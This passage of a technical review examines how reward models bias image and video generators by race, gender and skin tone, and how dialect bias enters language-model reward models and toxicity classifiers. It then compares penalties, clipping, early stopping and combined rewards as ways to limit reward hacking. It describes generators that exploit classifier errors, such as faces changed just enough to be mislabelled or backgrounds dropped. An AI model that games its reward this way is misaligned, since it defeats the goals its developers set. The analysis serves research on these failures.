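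A reversed-reward control suggests that disturbing the noise is not enough to cause the drift towards White. The researchers had tuned the starting noise to yield people the generators seldom depict, so almost any further change might have brought back the usual picture. In that case, the drift should also have appeared with $\lambda = -1$, where the same procedure lowers the score instead of raising it. But most images kept their non-White labels, and under HPS and ImageReward, some people's labels changed to Black.

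The control does not show that the rewards depend on race itself. More typical images might score higher, and the typical doctor depicted by these generators may be White.

The labels are a further weakness because they came from CLIP, which is related to several of the rewards. HPS and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and CLIP itself was one of the rewards tested. A CLIP model also guided the search for starting noise, so some starting images labelled non-White may have looked less clearly so to a viewer. The researchers used different versions of CLIP for the search and the labels, which only partly solves this problem. ImageReward is not a fine-tuned CLIP, so its 76.1% is probably more trustworthy than the other high figure. Skin tone was the obvious alternative for labelling, but estimates of it varied with lighting and shading.

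The experiment provides direct evidence, based on automatic labels, that raising a quality score can change who is depicted when the prompt doesn't specify this. For the reasons above, the 89.2% figure doesn't estimate how often HPS would change someone's race in ordinary use. The experiment also optimised noise rather than fine-tuning a model, and its starting images were far from a random sample.

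### Sexualised images

In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that stated the person's gender and sometimes race, along with an everyday activity, such as riding a bike or holding a book. They used a classifier to rate each image for sexual and other sensitive content before and after optimisation, and flagged any rated above "neutral". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest increase, 25 points, came from PickScore with PixArt-α.

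The researchers acknowledge that such classifiers may flag women's bodies more readily than men's. Comparing each image with its own starting point removes a constant bias, but the classifiers could still react more strongly to the same change in clothing on a woman than on a man. The researchers therefore also measured exposed body skin, excluding the face, as a proportion of the whole visible person. This measure doesn't require judging what counts as sexual, and under PickScore it rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

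The cause may be PickScore's training data, which came from a web app where anonymous users typed prompts and picked the image they liked better. A score learned from those choices reflects what the app's users wanted to see, even when the prompt had nothing to do with sex. Nobody has traced the effect to particular images in the dataset, so this remains a plausible guess.

### Scores for matched images

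The second part of the study involved no optimisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues took three existing datasets of matched images, in which the people differ mainly in perceived race or gender, and scored every version against the same prompt. They then fitted a regression for each reward model, dataset and prompt:

$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{race} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{gender} + \beta_3 \cdot (\text{race} \times \text{gender})$$

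The score $s$ is in standard deviations. If a reward measured only quality and fit to the prompt, and the images were perfectly matched, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ would all be close to zero for a prompt that mentions neither race nor gender.

HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to check whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, ranked images of White people first for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last.

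Because these scores don't depend on any generator's tendencies, they make it more likely that HPS and ImageReward themselves shifted the earlier images towards White. But if only average rank mattered, reversing the reward should have moved people towards the lowest-ranked group, Asian, yet some became Black. Perhaps lowering the score also darkened the pictures, but the study does not test this.

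The matching is also imperfect, because some versions differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and a reward model might respond to those differences. They would have to correlate with race or gender across several datasets to explain the whole pattern.

Gender affected scores most for prompts that named an occupation. In CausalFace, a dataset of faces, these made up an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences. The differences were smaller in images that showed a uniform or workplace, perhaps because these gave other evidence of the job. Men's faces tended to score higher for occupations in which most American workers are men, and women's faces for those in which most are women. However, men's faces still scored higher for a substantial number of occupations with a female majority, and the reverse did not happen for occupations with a male majority.

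Optimising for a score can exaggerate a demographic imbalance even when the score reflects the actual workforce. Men make up 73% of American ophthalmologists, and a score that reflected this share would rate a portrait of a man slightly above an equally good portrait of a woman. A generator trained to maximise that score would gain a little each time it replaced a woman with a man, so it would end up depicting only men unless something counteracted this.

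### Fine-tuning on a preference reward

For still images, the best evidence from training comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared versions of Stable Diffusion 2 fine-tuned on different rewards with the same reinforcement learning method. Their object reward is a detector's confidence that the image contains the things named in the prompt. A lower skin-tone distance means a more even mix of skin tones.

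| Trained on | ImageReward (higher is better) | Objects found (higher is better) | Skin-tone distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Objects | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone diversity | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

In a real training run that did not target any demographic outcome, optimising for ImageReward moved the skin-tone distribution further from an even one, increasing the distance from 0.567 to 0.659. If the three less common skin tones had equal shares, the most common tone rose from about 74% of the images to about 82%. On the same assumption, training for skin-tone diversity would lower that share by about as much, to about 67%.

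Training on objects left the skin tones almost unchanged, which suggests that fine-tuning alone doesn't narrow their range. But this is a weak control because its prompts asked for pairs of objects, such as an apple next to an avocado, while the ImageReward run used 1.5 million prompts written by real users.

Some of the drop in ImageReward after training for skin-tone diversity may be a penalty for the increased diversity itself, because ImageReward gives higher scores to White people in matched images. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a model rewarded for one aspect of its images may neglect their quality. They compare the drop to the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities when developers train a language model on human feedback. ImageReward's bias is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the object score also fell, from 0.098 to 0.076, and an object detector has no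 obvious reason to respond to skin tone. Separating the two effects would require asking people to compare the images, or scoring pictures of people with the same skin tone before and after training.

Training on all three rewards together avoided most of the conflict.

### From human choices to video

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced bias from human judgements through reward models to finished videos. They began with two public datasets in which people had chosen between images, and took the pairs where one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. In HPDv2, people chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. If people had no preference, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and about half the time for Pick-a-Pic, so the lean towards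 women in Pick-a-Pic could easily be chance.

Cai and colleagues then tested reward models trained on such data. They generated images of men and women from seven ethnic groups in 42 activities, and had the models score them against prompts that did not mention gender. HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, scored men 0.60 standard deviations above women. The doctors example at the start of this section is based on that figure. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored women slightly higher, as did HPSv2.1, whose training data are not public.

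The researchers then fine-tuned a video generator on each reward. To test cause and effect, they also trained two reward models on the same image pairs, one to always score the picture of the man higher and the other to always score the picture of the woman higher. The table converts the published scores into percentages.

| Reward used in training | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
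|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% | – |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% | – |

In all five cases, the share of men moved towards the gender that the reward scored higher on average. The two purpose-built rewards are the most convincing evidence, because they were built from the same pictures with opposite labels. The size of the shift is much less predictable. HPSv2.1 favoured women less than a seventh as strongly as the reward built to favour them, but it reduced the share of men slightly more. Something besides the average score gap must matter, such as which changes are easiest for the generator to make.

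Other rewards can also cancel a reward model's bias. T2V-Turbo, a published video model, used HPSv2.1 along with two models that compare videos with text. The share of men in its videos was 92%, against 88% for the model it was based on, although using HPSv2.1 alone had greatly reduced the share of men.

Cai and colleagues report how far each ethnic group's share lies above or below an even split. Their published numbers only add up if an even split means one divided by the number of groups that appeared at all, which fell from four to two after training on HPSv2.0. The reported excess of White people fell from 0.64 to 0.37, but their actual share, calculated from these scores, only fell from 89% to 87%. With HPSv2.1 the excess also fell, to 0.43, while the share rose to 93%. A generator could in principle improve its score on such a measure by no longer depicting a rare group.

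Results for HPS also differ between the two studies of reward models. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranked White people highest, whereas Cai and colleagues found that both versions scored White people slightly below average in their test images. The studies used different images and prompts, and a reward model's racial bias evidently depends on both, so a developer cannot safely assume that a bias measured on one set of images will hold for another.

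Training also made people's appearance more consistent within each video. Automatic gender labels were the same in every sampled frame in 88.5% of the original model's videos and in 98.3% after training on HPSv2.0. Most of this looks like an ordinary gain in quality, because it is a defect in any video if a person's apparent gender changes between frames. Cai and colleagues describe the change as bias becoming more persistent, but it makes an existing skew easier to notice without adding to it.

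### Dialect and toxicity in language models

A similar problem had appeared several years earlier in text, when researchers used toxicity classifiers, which score text for rude or abusive language, to clean up language models. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2, an early language model, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method, which follows a toxicity classifier's gradient while the model writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream American English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose disproportionately on harmless tweets in African American English, and the effect grew with the strength of the treatment. Before treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times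 as high on that dialect as on mainstream American English. At the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) showed in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that the score itself is easy to improve. For 44% of harmless prompts, the classifier rated at least one of the original model's 25 continuations as toxic. Combining three simple methods reduced this to 1%. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but after strong detoxification they often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still rated as toxic. The model also became worse at covering texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects.

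Those changes were observed in language models, whereas more recent work examines the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, mostly without training anything with them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts with a better and a worse reply. Each prompt and its replies appeared in mainstream English and in an automatic translation into African American English. On average, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often in the translated version. Even when the prompt was in African American English, all 17 gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English.

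Automatic translation can produce awkward sentences, which a reward model might score lower for reasons unrelated to dialect. On texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, and nine scored the African American English version significantly higher. The tweets had no prompts, so they don't closely match the way reward models are normally used, but these results weaken the case that reward models generally penalise the dialect.

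*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found similarly inconsistent results in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a problem written in mainstream English and in African American English. On average, scores were slightly higher with mainstream English for algorithm problems and with African American English for logic and planning problems. This test also varied the dialect of the question, not the reply. A chatbot cannot choose its questions during training, so such a gap would not push it towards either dialect, at least when training compares replies to the same prompt. The finding by Mire and colleagues about replies is more relevant to what a chatbot would learn to write. It is reasonable to infer that training on these rewards would steer it towards mainstream English, but neither study tested this.

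### Reward hacking or a biased reward

Suppose the people who compare images choose a White doctor over an equally well-drawn Black doctor more often than not. A reward model that learns this preference has learned its task correctly, and a generator that then depicts more White doctors is correctly optimising a biased reward. The mistake was to treat those choices as a measure of quality alone. Now suppose they have no such preference, but the White doctors in the training images happened to be sharper. The reward model may learn to reward whiteness as a sign of sharpness, a result those people would not endorse.

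Both cases are reward hacking, in the broad sense of the term, if the developers wanted better pictures of the same range of people. If they only wanted pictures that raters like, the first case is not reward hacking. By that standard, the training run on ImageReward worked even though skin tones became less varied, because human raters preferred its images to those of the original model and several rival methods.

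Existing evidence rarely settles which case applies. HPDv2 and HPSv2.0 both lean towards men, which suggests that some of the bias comes from human choices. But people may have chosen those pictures for their quality, if the generators drew men better. A direct test would show people the matched images and compare their choices with the reward model's scores. In text, Xu and colleagues point to both causes. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often misjudge it as toxic, which is a bias in the judgements. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so words for those groups occur disproportionately in toxic text, and a classifier can mistake the words for the abuse.

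The remedy depends on the source of the bias. If the reward model has learned an accidental association, more and better-matched comparisons from the same annotators should weaken it, and combining the model with reward models that make different mistakes may help. If the annotators' choices are biased, a more accurate reward model will reproduce that bias more accurately, and other reward models trained on similar choices will probably share it. Developers then have to change what they ask for, such as by giving annotators different instructions or adding an explicit target for who is depicted.

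Limiting how far training can go reduces the damage in either case, but training still moves the generator in the wrong direction. In the example of the twenty doctors, stopping after one round of selection would leave men at 77% instead of 87%, which is still further from an even split than the generator's original 70%.

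## Penalties that keep the generator close to the original

Developers usually restrain reward training by charging the generator for departing from its original behaviour. They keep a frozen copy of the original, the reference model, and measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then tries to maximise

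$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[R(x)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the trained generator's distribution of images for a prompt, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator's distribution, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original. The second expectation is the KL divergence. It is zero when both generators have the same probability of producing each image, and large when the trained generator often produces images that the original almost never produces.

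If each image has a fixed reward, the best distribution under this objective is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x) \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the original distribution with high-reward images made more common. At $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward makes an image about 2.7 times as common relative to the others. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is almost 500 million, so the penalty hardly restrains a reward difference of that size.

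### From whole images to denoising steps

Nobody can easily calculate this divergence for a diffusion model, because many different sequences of denoising steps can lead to the same picture. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a common substitute that compares the two models at every step. Each step draws from a normal distribution around a predicted mean, and both models use the same variance. The divergence for one step is therefore proportional to the squared distance between their predictions, and the penalty becomes

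$$\lambda \sum_{t} \left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the noise that the trained and original models predict at step $t$, and $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. This simplified formula gives every step the same weight. With the exact weight for each step, the sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images. It can overstate the difference because it also penalises a generator for producing the same images through different intermediate steps.

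Chen and colleagues use a penalty of this kind in Fair-GRPO, with $\beta = 0.05$, and consider it crucial for preventing reward hacking that harms image quality. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FID improved from 143.3 to 135.1, while a score for visual appeal fell from 5.79 to 5.76. Images for five prompts about ordinary scenes and objects, such as a café or vegetables, looked much the same as before. But the team reports no runs with other values of $\beta$, so we don't know how much the penalty contributed to these results.

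A value of $\lambda$ that works for one generator may fail for another. Jena and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 50 with preference rewards. When they trained on PickScore, Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at 10. The larger SDXL produced good images at 10. Each attempt took four hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Chen and colleagues used the same value, 0.05, for two generators with different architectures.

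### Where the penalty leaves the gender split

When the reward measures fairness, the reference model is the biased generator that the developers want to change. The penalty therefore limits the intended improvement as well as any unwanted side effects.

Suppose the original generator depicts women in 10% of its portraits of doctors, and let $p$ now stand for their share during training. Under Fair-GRPO, each woman earns $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ and each man earns the same amount with the opposite sign. The difference is $-2\,\text{logit}(p)$, where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training comes to rest when this difference exactly offsets the pull of the reference model:

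$$\text{logit}(p) = \text{logit}(0.1) - \frac{2\,\text{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

Since $\text{logit}(0.1) = -2.197$, this gives

$$\text{logit}(p) = \frac{-2.197}{1 + 2/\beta}$$

| $\beta$ | Share of women at rest |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 17% |

With any penalty, the share stops short of half. At Fair-GRPO's setting the shortfall is only about one percentage point, but a developer who raised $\beta$ to 1 to suppress odd-looking images would leave almost half of the original gap in place. The penalty also preserves more of the gap when the original skew is worse. At $\beta = 1$, a prompt that starts with 30% women ends at 43%, and one that starts with 1% ends at 18%.

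These figures assume very large groups, an exact KL divergence, and a generator that can change the share of women without changing how it draws either gender. They also leave out reward clipping and standardisation. Clipping would make no difference here, because the rewards exceed Fair-GRPO's limit of 5 only when one gender falls below 0.7%. Standardisation matters more, because it stops the rewards from shrinking as the split becomes more even. If every batch were large and standardised with its own mean and spread, the resting point at $\beta = 1$ would be about 45%.

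The penalty is therefore unlikely to be the main reason some of Fair-GRPO's results stayed far from an even gender split. For an "aggressive" person, the rarer gender's share reached only about 9%, compared with 47% under the formula. Poor transfer from the training prompts is a more likely cause.

### Real changes and misleading ones

A penalty would be especially useful if it were smaller for depicting more women than for producing men whom the classifier labels female. There is a good argument that the exact KL divergence does this, because it compares how often images occur, not how much their pixels differ.

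Suppose 10% of the original portraits show women, 0.01% show men labelled female, and the rest show men labelled correctly. Training can reach an even count by raising the share of women to 50%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.51 from the original. Leaving women at 10% and raising mislabelled men to 40% would earn the same reward, but the divergence would be 3.02, about six times as large. At the optimum, images with equal rewards keep their original proportions relative to each other, so women would still outnumber mislabelled men by a thousand to one.

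This protection depends on those original proportions. In Chen and colleagues' test of the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the classifier assigned the rarer gender to about five of 1,000 images of an "aggressive" person. If two of those five labels were wrong, balancing the labels while keeping that three-to-two ratio would give 30% real examples of the rarer gender and 20% mislabelled portraits. The penalty helps least with the groups that the original model almost never depicts, which most need a fairness reward.

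A second weakness is that the step-by-step substitute used in training depends on the size of each change. In the earlier example of a simplified classifier, altering 150,528 brightness values by 1/255 each was enough to flip a label, and the squared size of that change is about 2.3. Redrawing a face might change a quarter of the values by 0.2 each, for a squared size of about 1,500. A squared-distance penalty on the finished pixels would therefore be about 650 times smaller for the misleading change than for the real one.

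The comparison is less one-sided for a penalty on noise predictions. A small change at an early step can make the generator produce a different person, and the original model can then complete the portrait with no further change. The exact formula also penalises late changes more heavily because it gives late steps more weight. The penalty for a real demographic change therefore depends on when the generator makes it.

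The KL penalty probably guards fairly well against images unlike anything the original generator would produce, but it is much less convincing as a guard against ordinary-looking portraits with wrong labels. No published experiment has settled this by training on one fairness reward at several penalty strengths and having people check the faces.

### Penalties on individual images

Shen and colleagues compare images one by one. For each picture $x^{(i)}$, they generate a counterpart $o^{(i)}$ from the same noise and prompt with the frozen original, and penalise differences in the CLIP and DINO embeddings:

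$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[2 - \cos\!\left(\text{CLIP}(x^{(i)}), \text{CLIP}(o^{(i)})\right) - \cos\!\left(\text{DINO}(x^{(i)}), \text{DINO}(o^{(i)})\right)\right]$$

This conflicts with fairness more sharply than the KL divergence does. If a realistic image of a woman replaces one of a man, the loss rises because the two images differ, even though the original generator might have produced the same image from different noise.

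This is why Shen and colleagues relax the penalty most on faces that need a new label. The background of such a picture gets an intermediate weight, which makes training less likely to replace, say, the hospital behind a doctor. Pictures without a face get only the similarity loss, and in group portraits only the largest face counts.

A second loss is meant to keep the altered faces realistic. It compares each generated face with the most similar real one in CelebA and FairFace:

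$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{face}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \max_{F}\, \cos\!\left(\text{emb}(\text{face}^{(i)}), \text{emb}(F)\right)\right]$$

Here $F$ ranges over the real faces, and $\text{emb}$ turns a face into a list of numbers. The loss encourages realism, but the matching photograph doesn't have to show someone from the target group, so a portrait meant to show a woman can have a low loss if it closely resembles a real man.

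The results fit this reading. The U-Net version that misled the classifier also stayed closest to the original images, so the similarity loss would have penalised it little. Comparing each face only with photographs of its target group would in principle close this gap, but training could still exploit mistakes in the face embedding. Shen and colleagues preferred to fine-tune the text encoder instead.

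### Real images as an anchor

A third option is to keep training on real pictures. Zhang and colleagues follow each round of reward updates with an update on the original task of removing noise from captioned images. They draw these from a 12-million-image subset of LAION-5B, a collection gathered from the web, which they filtered for visual appeal. The combined loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) \right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

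where $\epsilon$ is the noise added to a real image and $z_t$ is the noisy result.

Here $\beta$ pulls the generator towards a collection of images instead of the original model. The effect on fairness depends on who appears in those images. Web images presumably gave the original generator much of its skew, so more of them may well work against a skin-tone reward. Zhang and colleagues compared image quality with and without this term, but not skin tones.

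Developers could choose a more balanced collection of images. Chen and colleagues tried something similar as a baseline, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the images assembled for their classifier, without any fairness reward. Their combined fairness index rose from 0.521 to 0.619, compared with 0.677 for Fair-GRPO. But the score for visual appeal fell from 5.79 to 5.34, a much larger drop than under Fair-GRPO. Training on a collection of faces evidently changes the style of the pictures as well as the people in them.

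### Limits on each update

Zhang et al. and Chen et al. also clip the updates. For each denoising step, they divide the probability of the generator's choice after an update by its probability before. Once this ratio differs from 1 by more than a set limit in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. Zhang et al. set this limit at 0.0001.

Clipping prevents a single noisy batch from changing the generator abruptly, but it does not limit the total change, because each round starts from the updated generator. If one update raised the probability of each of the 50 denoising steps by the full 0.01%, a picture would become about 0.5% more likely, and a thousand such updates would make it almost 150 times as likely. The effect of a small but consistent reward for mislabelled faces could therefore accumulate despite the clipping.

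### Why a fixed score makes images alike

Jena and colleagues prove that some restraint is necessary whenever training maximises a score for individual images. The average reward is $\int p(x)\, r(x)\, dx$. Giving any probability to an image below the top score lowers this average, so the best unrestricted generator produces only the top-scoring image for each prompt. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is equally good. This holds for any reward, including one that matches human taste perfectly.

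The proof also explains why an earlier remedy failed. Other researchers had randomly switched off more than 95% of a reward model's parameters during training, hoping to make it harder to exploit. But the average over those random choices is still a fixed score with its own highest-scoring image.

Real generators are less flexible than the proof assumes, but they show the same tendency. After Jena and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on PickScore, its pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn lost the original model's variety of poses and backgrounds. This collapse occurred even though they trained only low-rank adapters (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to the network. They call this loss of variety reward hacking, which fits the broad sense of the term if the developers wanted varied pictures, as they nearly always do.

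The proof does not carry over directly to a fairness score for a whole set of images. An average of fixed image scores changes linearly as probability moves from one image to another, so its maximum lies at an extreme. But entropy is highest at an even split, and a generator that draws only women gets the worst possible score. In the simplified example above, Fair-GRPO's rewards have the same effect as maximising twice the entropy of the gender split.

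The proof does apply to $R_{\text{shift}}$, Chen and Foussereau's reward for individual images, which is why their generator went past an even split and ended up depicting only women.

Within a group, a set-level reward produces the tie that Jena and colleagues mention, because all portraits labelled female receive the same reward. Adding a quality score breaks the tie. Without a penalty, the generator that maximises the total reward would then draw only two faces per prompt, the highest-scoring woman and the highest-scoring man, in equal numbers. This is possible in principle, and a penalty for moving away from the original generator is one way to discourage it.

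### Letting the original model begin the picture

Jena and colleagues argue that the KL penalty restrains the wrong generation steps. The early steps settle the general content of a picture, so they need strong restraint to preserve variety. A penalty on the final steps mostly prevents the improvements that the reward was meant to bring.

Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, leaves training alone and changes how the finished model draws. At each step, it blends the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models:

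$$f(x_t, t) = \gamma(t)\, f_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t) + \left(1 - \gamma(t)\right) f_\theta(x_t, t)$$

The weight $\gamma$ starts at 1, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end, so the original model begins the image and the fine-tuned one finishes it. Users can try different schedules without retraining.

For generators trained with PickScore, this method gave a better trade-off between reward and variety than either a KL penalty or LoRA scaling, which shrinks the weights learned in fine-tuning. The advantage was smaller with HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the guided images to those of the unrestrained model for both variety and quality.

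Jena and colleagues tested only preference rewards and did not measure who appeared in the pictures. The method looks promising for a developer who wants better-looking images without changing the mix of people, since the original model would still determine much of who is depicted. This is a problem for a fairness reward, because if gender takes shape in the early steps, the biased original model would determine it.

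How much of the fairness gain would survive depends on the timing. Han and colleagues' LightFair also uses the original text encoder for the early steps, yet it more than halved their measure of gender bias, so those steps cannot fully determine the gender of the person shown. But Jena and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a high-reward image lies close to the one the original model has started. They expect this to hold for changes of style, but less reliably for changes in the number or arrangement of objects. Replacing one person with another may also be too large a change.

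### Penalising only doubtful images

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong. If a high-scoring image really is good, discouraging the generator from producing it just slows training.

To find the doubtful cases, they rank the images in each batch by the training reward and again by two other models, ImageReward and a predictor of visual appeal. An image that ranks much higher on the first list than on the others is suspect. If $w$ is the share of the batch that an image beats, $\tilde R$ is the training reward and $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the other two, the uncertainty is

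$$U(x) = w(\tilde R(x)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[w(\hat R_1(x)) + w(\hat R_2(x))\right]$$

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest uncertainty, at first the top 10%. It replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. It also gives more credit to good images that differ from the others in their group.

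The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for two training goals, legible text and correct arrangements of objects. Training did not use HPSv3, a preference model.

| Goal and method | Score on the goal | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text: no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text: fixed KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text: GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
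| Objects: original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Objects: no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Objects: fixed KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Objects: GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO scored as well on the goals as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, but HPSv3 was higher with the fixed penalty in both cases. The gain in variety for objects is weaker evidence than it looks, because He and colleagues measured variety with DINOv3, the same image model they used to choose which pictures got extra credit.

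Another of their tests is closer to the problem of rare groups. They trained the generator to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original managed 1% of the time. With a fixed penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the trained generator succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO. A strong penalty can evidently make it harder for a generator to learn things the original almost never did.

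He and colleagues did not test a fairness reward or measure demographics. In principle, their moving reference would ease the conflict in the doctors example. At $\beta = 1$, training that starts from 10% women settles at 32%. If the developers then made that generator the new reference, training would settle at 44%, and after a second replacement at 48%. But after each replacement, the penalty no longer measures distance from the original generator. Mislabelled faces that the penalty failed to prevent in one round would become part of the reference for the next.

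The test for doubtful images would also need to change. ImageReward tends to score White people higher, so portraits of underrepresented people could rank high on a skin-tone reward but low on ImageReward. The penalty would then apply to the change the developers wanted. Attribute classifiers would suit the comparison better, provided they did not make the same mistakes as the training classifier.

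### Early stopping

Developers can also stop training before it has gone too far. If each image has a fixed reward, stopping the idealised training from the example of gender and age after time $\tau$ gives

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x) \exp\left(\tau R(x)\right)$$

This is the optimum under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/\tau$. Stopping early and penalising departures from the original would then produce the same set of generators. Early stopping takes less compute, because developers can save copies of all of them during a single run.

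In practice, developers who use a penalty may still need to choose when to stop training. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on object arrangements with DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement learning method, and a fixed KL penalty. Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the score on the goal rose from 0.72 to 0.90, but HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and the score for visual appeal from 4.87 to 4.55. Stopping at 400 steps would have avoided these declines but given up much of the improvement on the goal.

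For fairness, developers need labels from a source other than the training classifier, preferably people, to decide when to stop.

Even with perfect labels, a single stopping point may not suit every prompt. For example, suppose a fixed reward for depicting women is applied to two prompts whose images initially show 10% and 30% women. In the idealised training, the second prompt is already at 79% when the first reaches an even split. A reward based on counts avoids this overshoot because it weakens as each prompt approaches balance. With that reward, stopping early leaves both prompts short of an even split, and the more skewed one is further behind.

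## Changing the reward so that it is harder to exploit

Penalties and early stopping limit how far a generator optimises its reward, but they don't correct errors in the reward. Developers can also change the reward, for instance by adding a second score, smoothing the first one or comparing whole sets of images with real photographs. Most of these methods come from work on image quality, and few researchers have tested them on fairness.

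### Several rewards at once

Training a generator on two scores reduces what it gains by raising one at the expense of the other. The main test that includes a fairness reward is Zhang and colleagues' model trained jointly on ImageReward, object detection and skin-tone diversity. It scored 0.701 on ImageReward, compared with 0.783 for the model trained on ImageReward alone. Its distance from an equal mix of skin tones was 0.499, compared with 0.479 for the model trained on skin-tone diversity alone.

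They report that the joint model's raw scores were over 80% of the specialised models' scores on all three measures. Measured as improvement over the original Stable Diffusion 2, the joint model kept 84% of the specialised models' gain on ImageReward, 77% on skin tone and 66% on objects. If the three less common skin tones had equal shares, the most common one made up about 68% of the joint model's images, compared with 67% after training for skin tone alone and 82% after training on ImageReward alone. The fairness reward therefore cancelled nearly all of ImageReward's pull towards one skin tone.

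In each round, however, the generator made pictures for prompts from all three tasks, and each reward scored only the pictures for its own task. ImageReward could improve the skin-tone portraits only indirectly, because the same network makes all the pictures. This seems to have improved their general appearance, since the joint model's portraits of occupations looked better to Zhang and colleagues than those from skin-tone training alone. But a portrait that the skin-tone classifier misclassified would still have received its full reward.

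Scoring every portrait with several rewards is stricter. Suppose two gender classifiers each mislabel 2% of the portraits of men as female, and a portrait counts as female only if both agree. If their errors are independent, both classifiers mislabel only 0.04% of those portraits. If half of each classifier's errors coincide, both mislabel 1%, so the second classifier removes only half of the opportunities for hacking. Adding the two scores together is less strict than requiring both to agree, because a large gain on one can make up for a loss on the other.

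A fairness reward can also counteract a biased quality score, though not completely. HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations above women in the video study. If developers add that score, in standard deviations, to the Fair-GRPO reward, and men's share is $p_m$, the average portrait of a man earns

$$0.6 - 2\,\text{logit}(p_m)$$

more than the average portrait of a woman. Training comes to rest where this is zero, at 57% men. Doubling the weight of the fairness reward brings the share down to 54%. The calculation assumes a constant score gap and no other restraint on training. A fairness reward for gender would also do nothing about a quality score's preference for young or White people.

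### When the rewards miss the same thing

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained generators on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement. The generators learned to draw the objects correctly but simplified or omitted the background. When the researchers added HPS, which rewards attractive pictures, the backgrounds returned. The shortcuts could still take over with long enough training, and the researchers recommend early stopping as an additional safeguard. A KL penalty mainly delayed the shortcuts.

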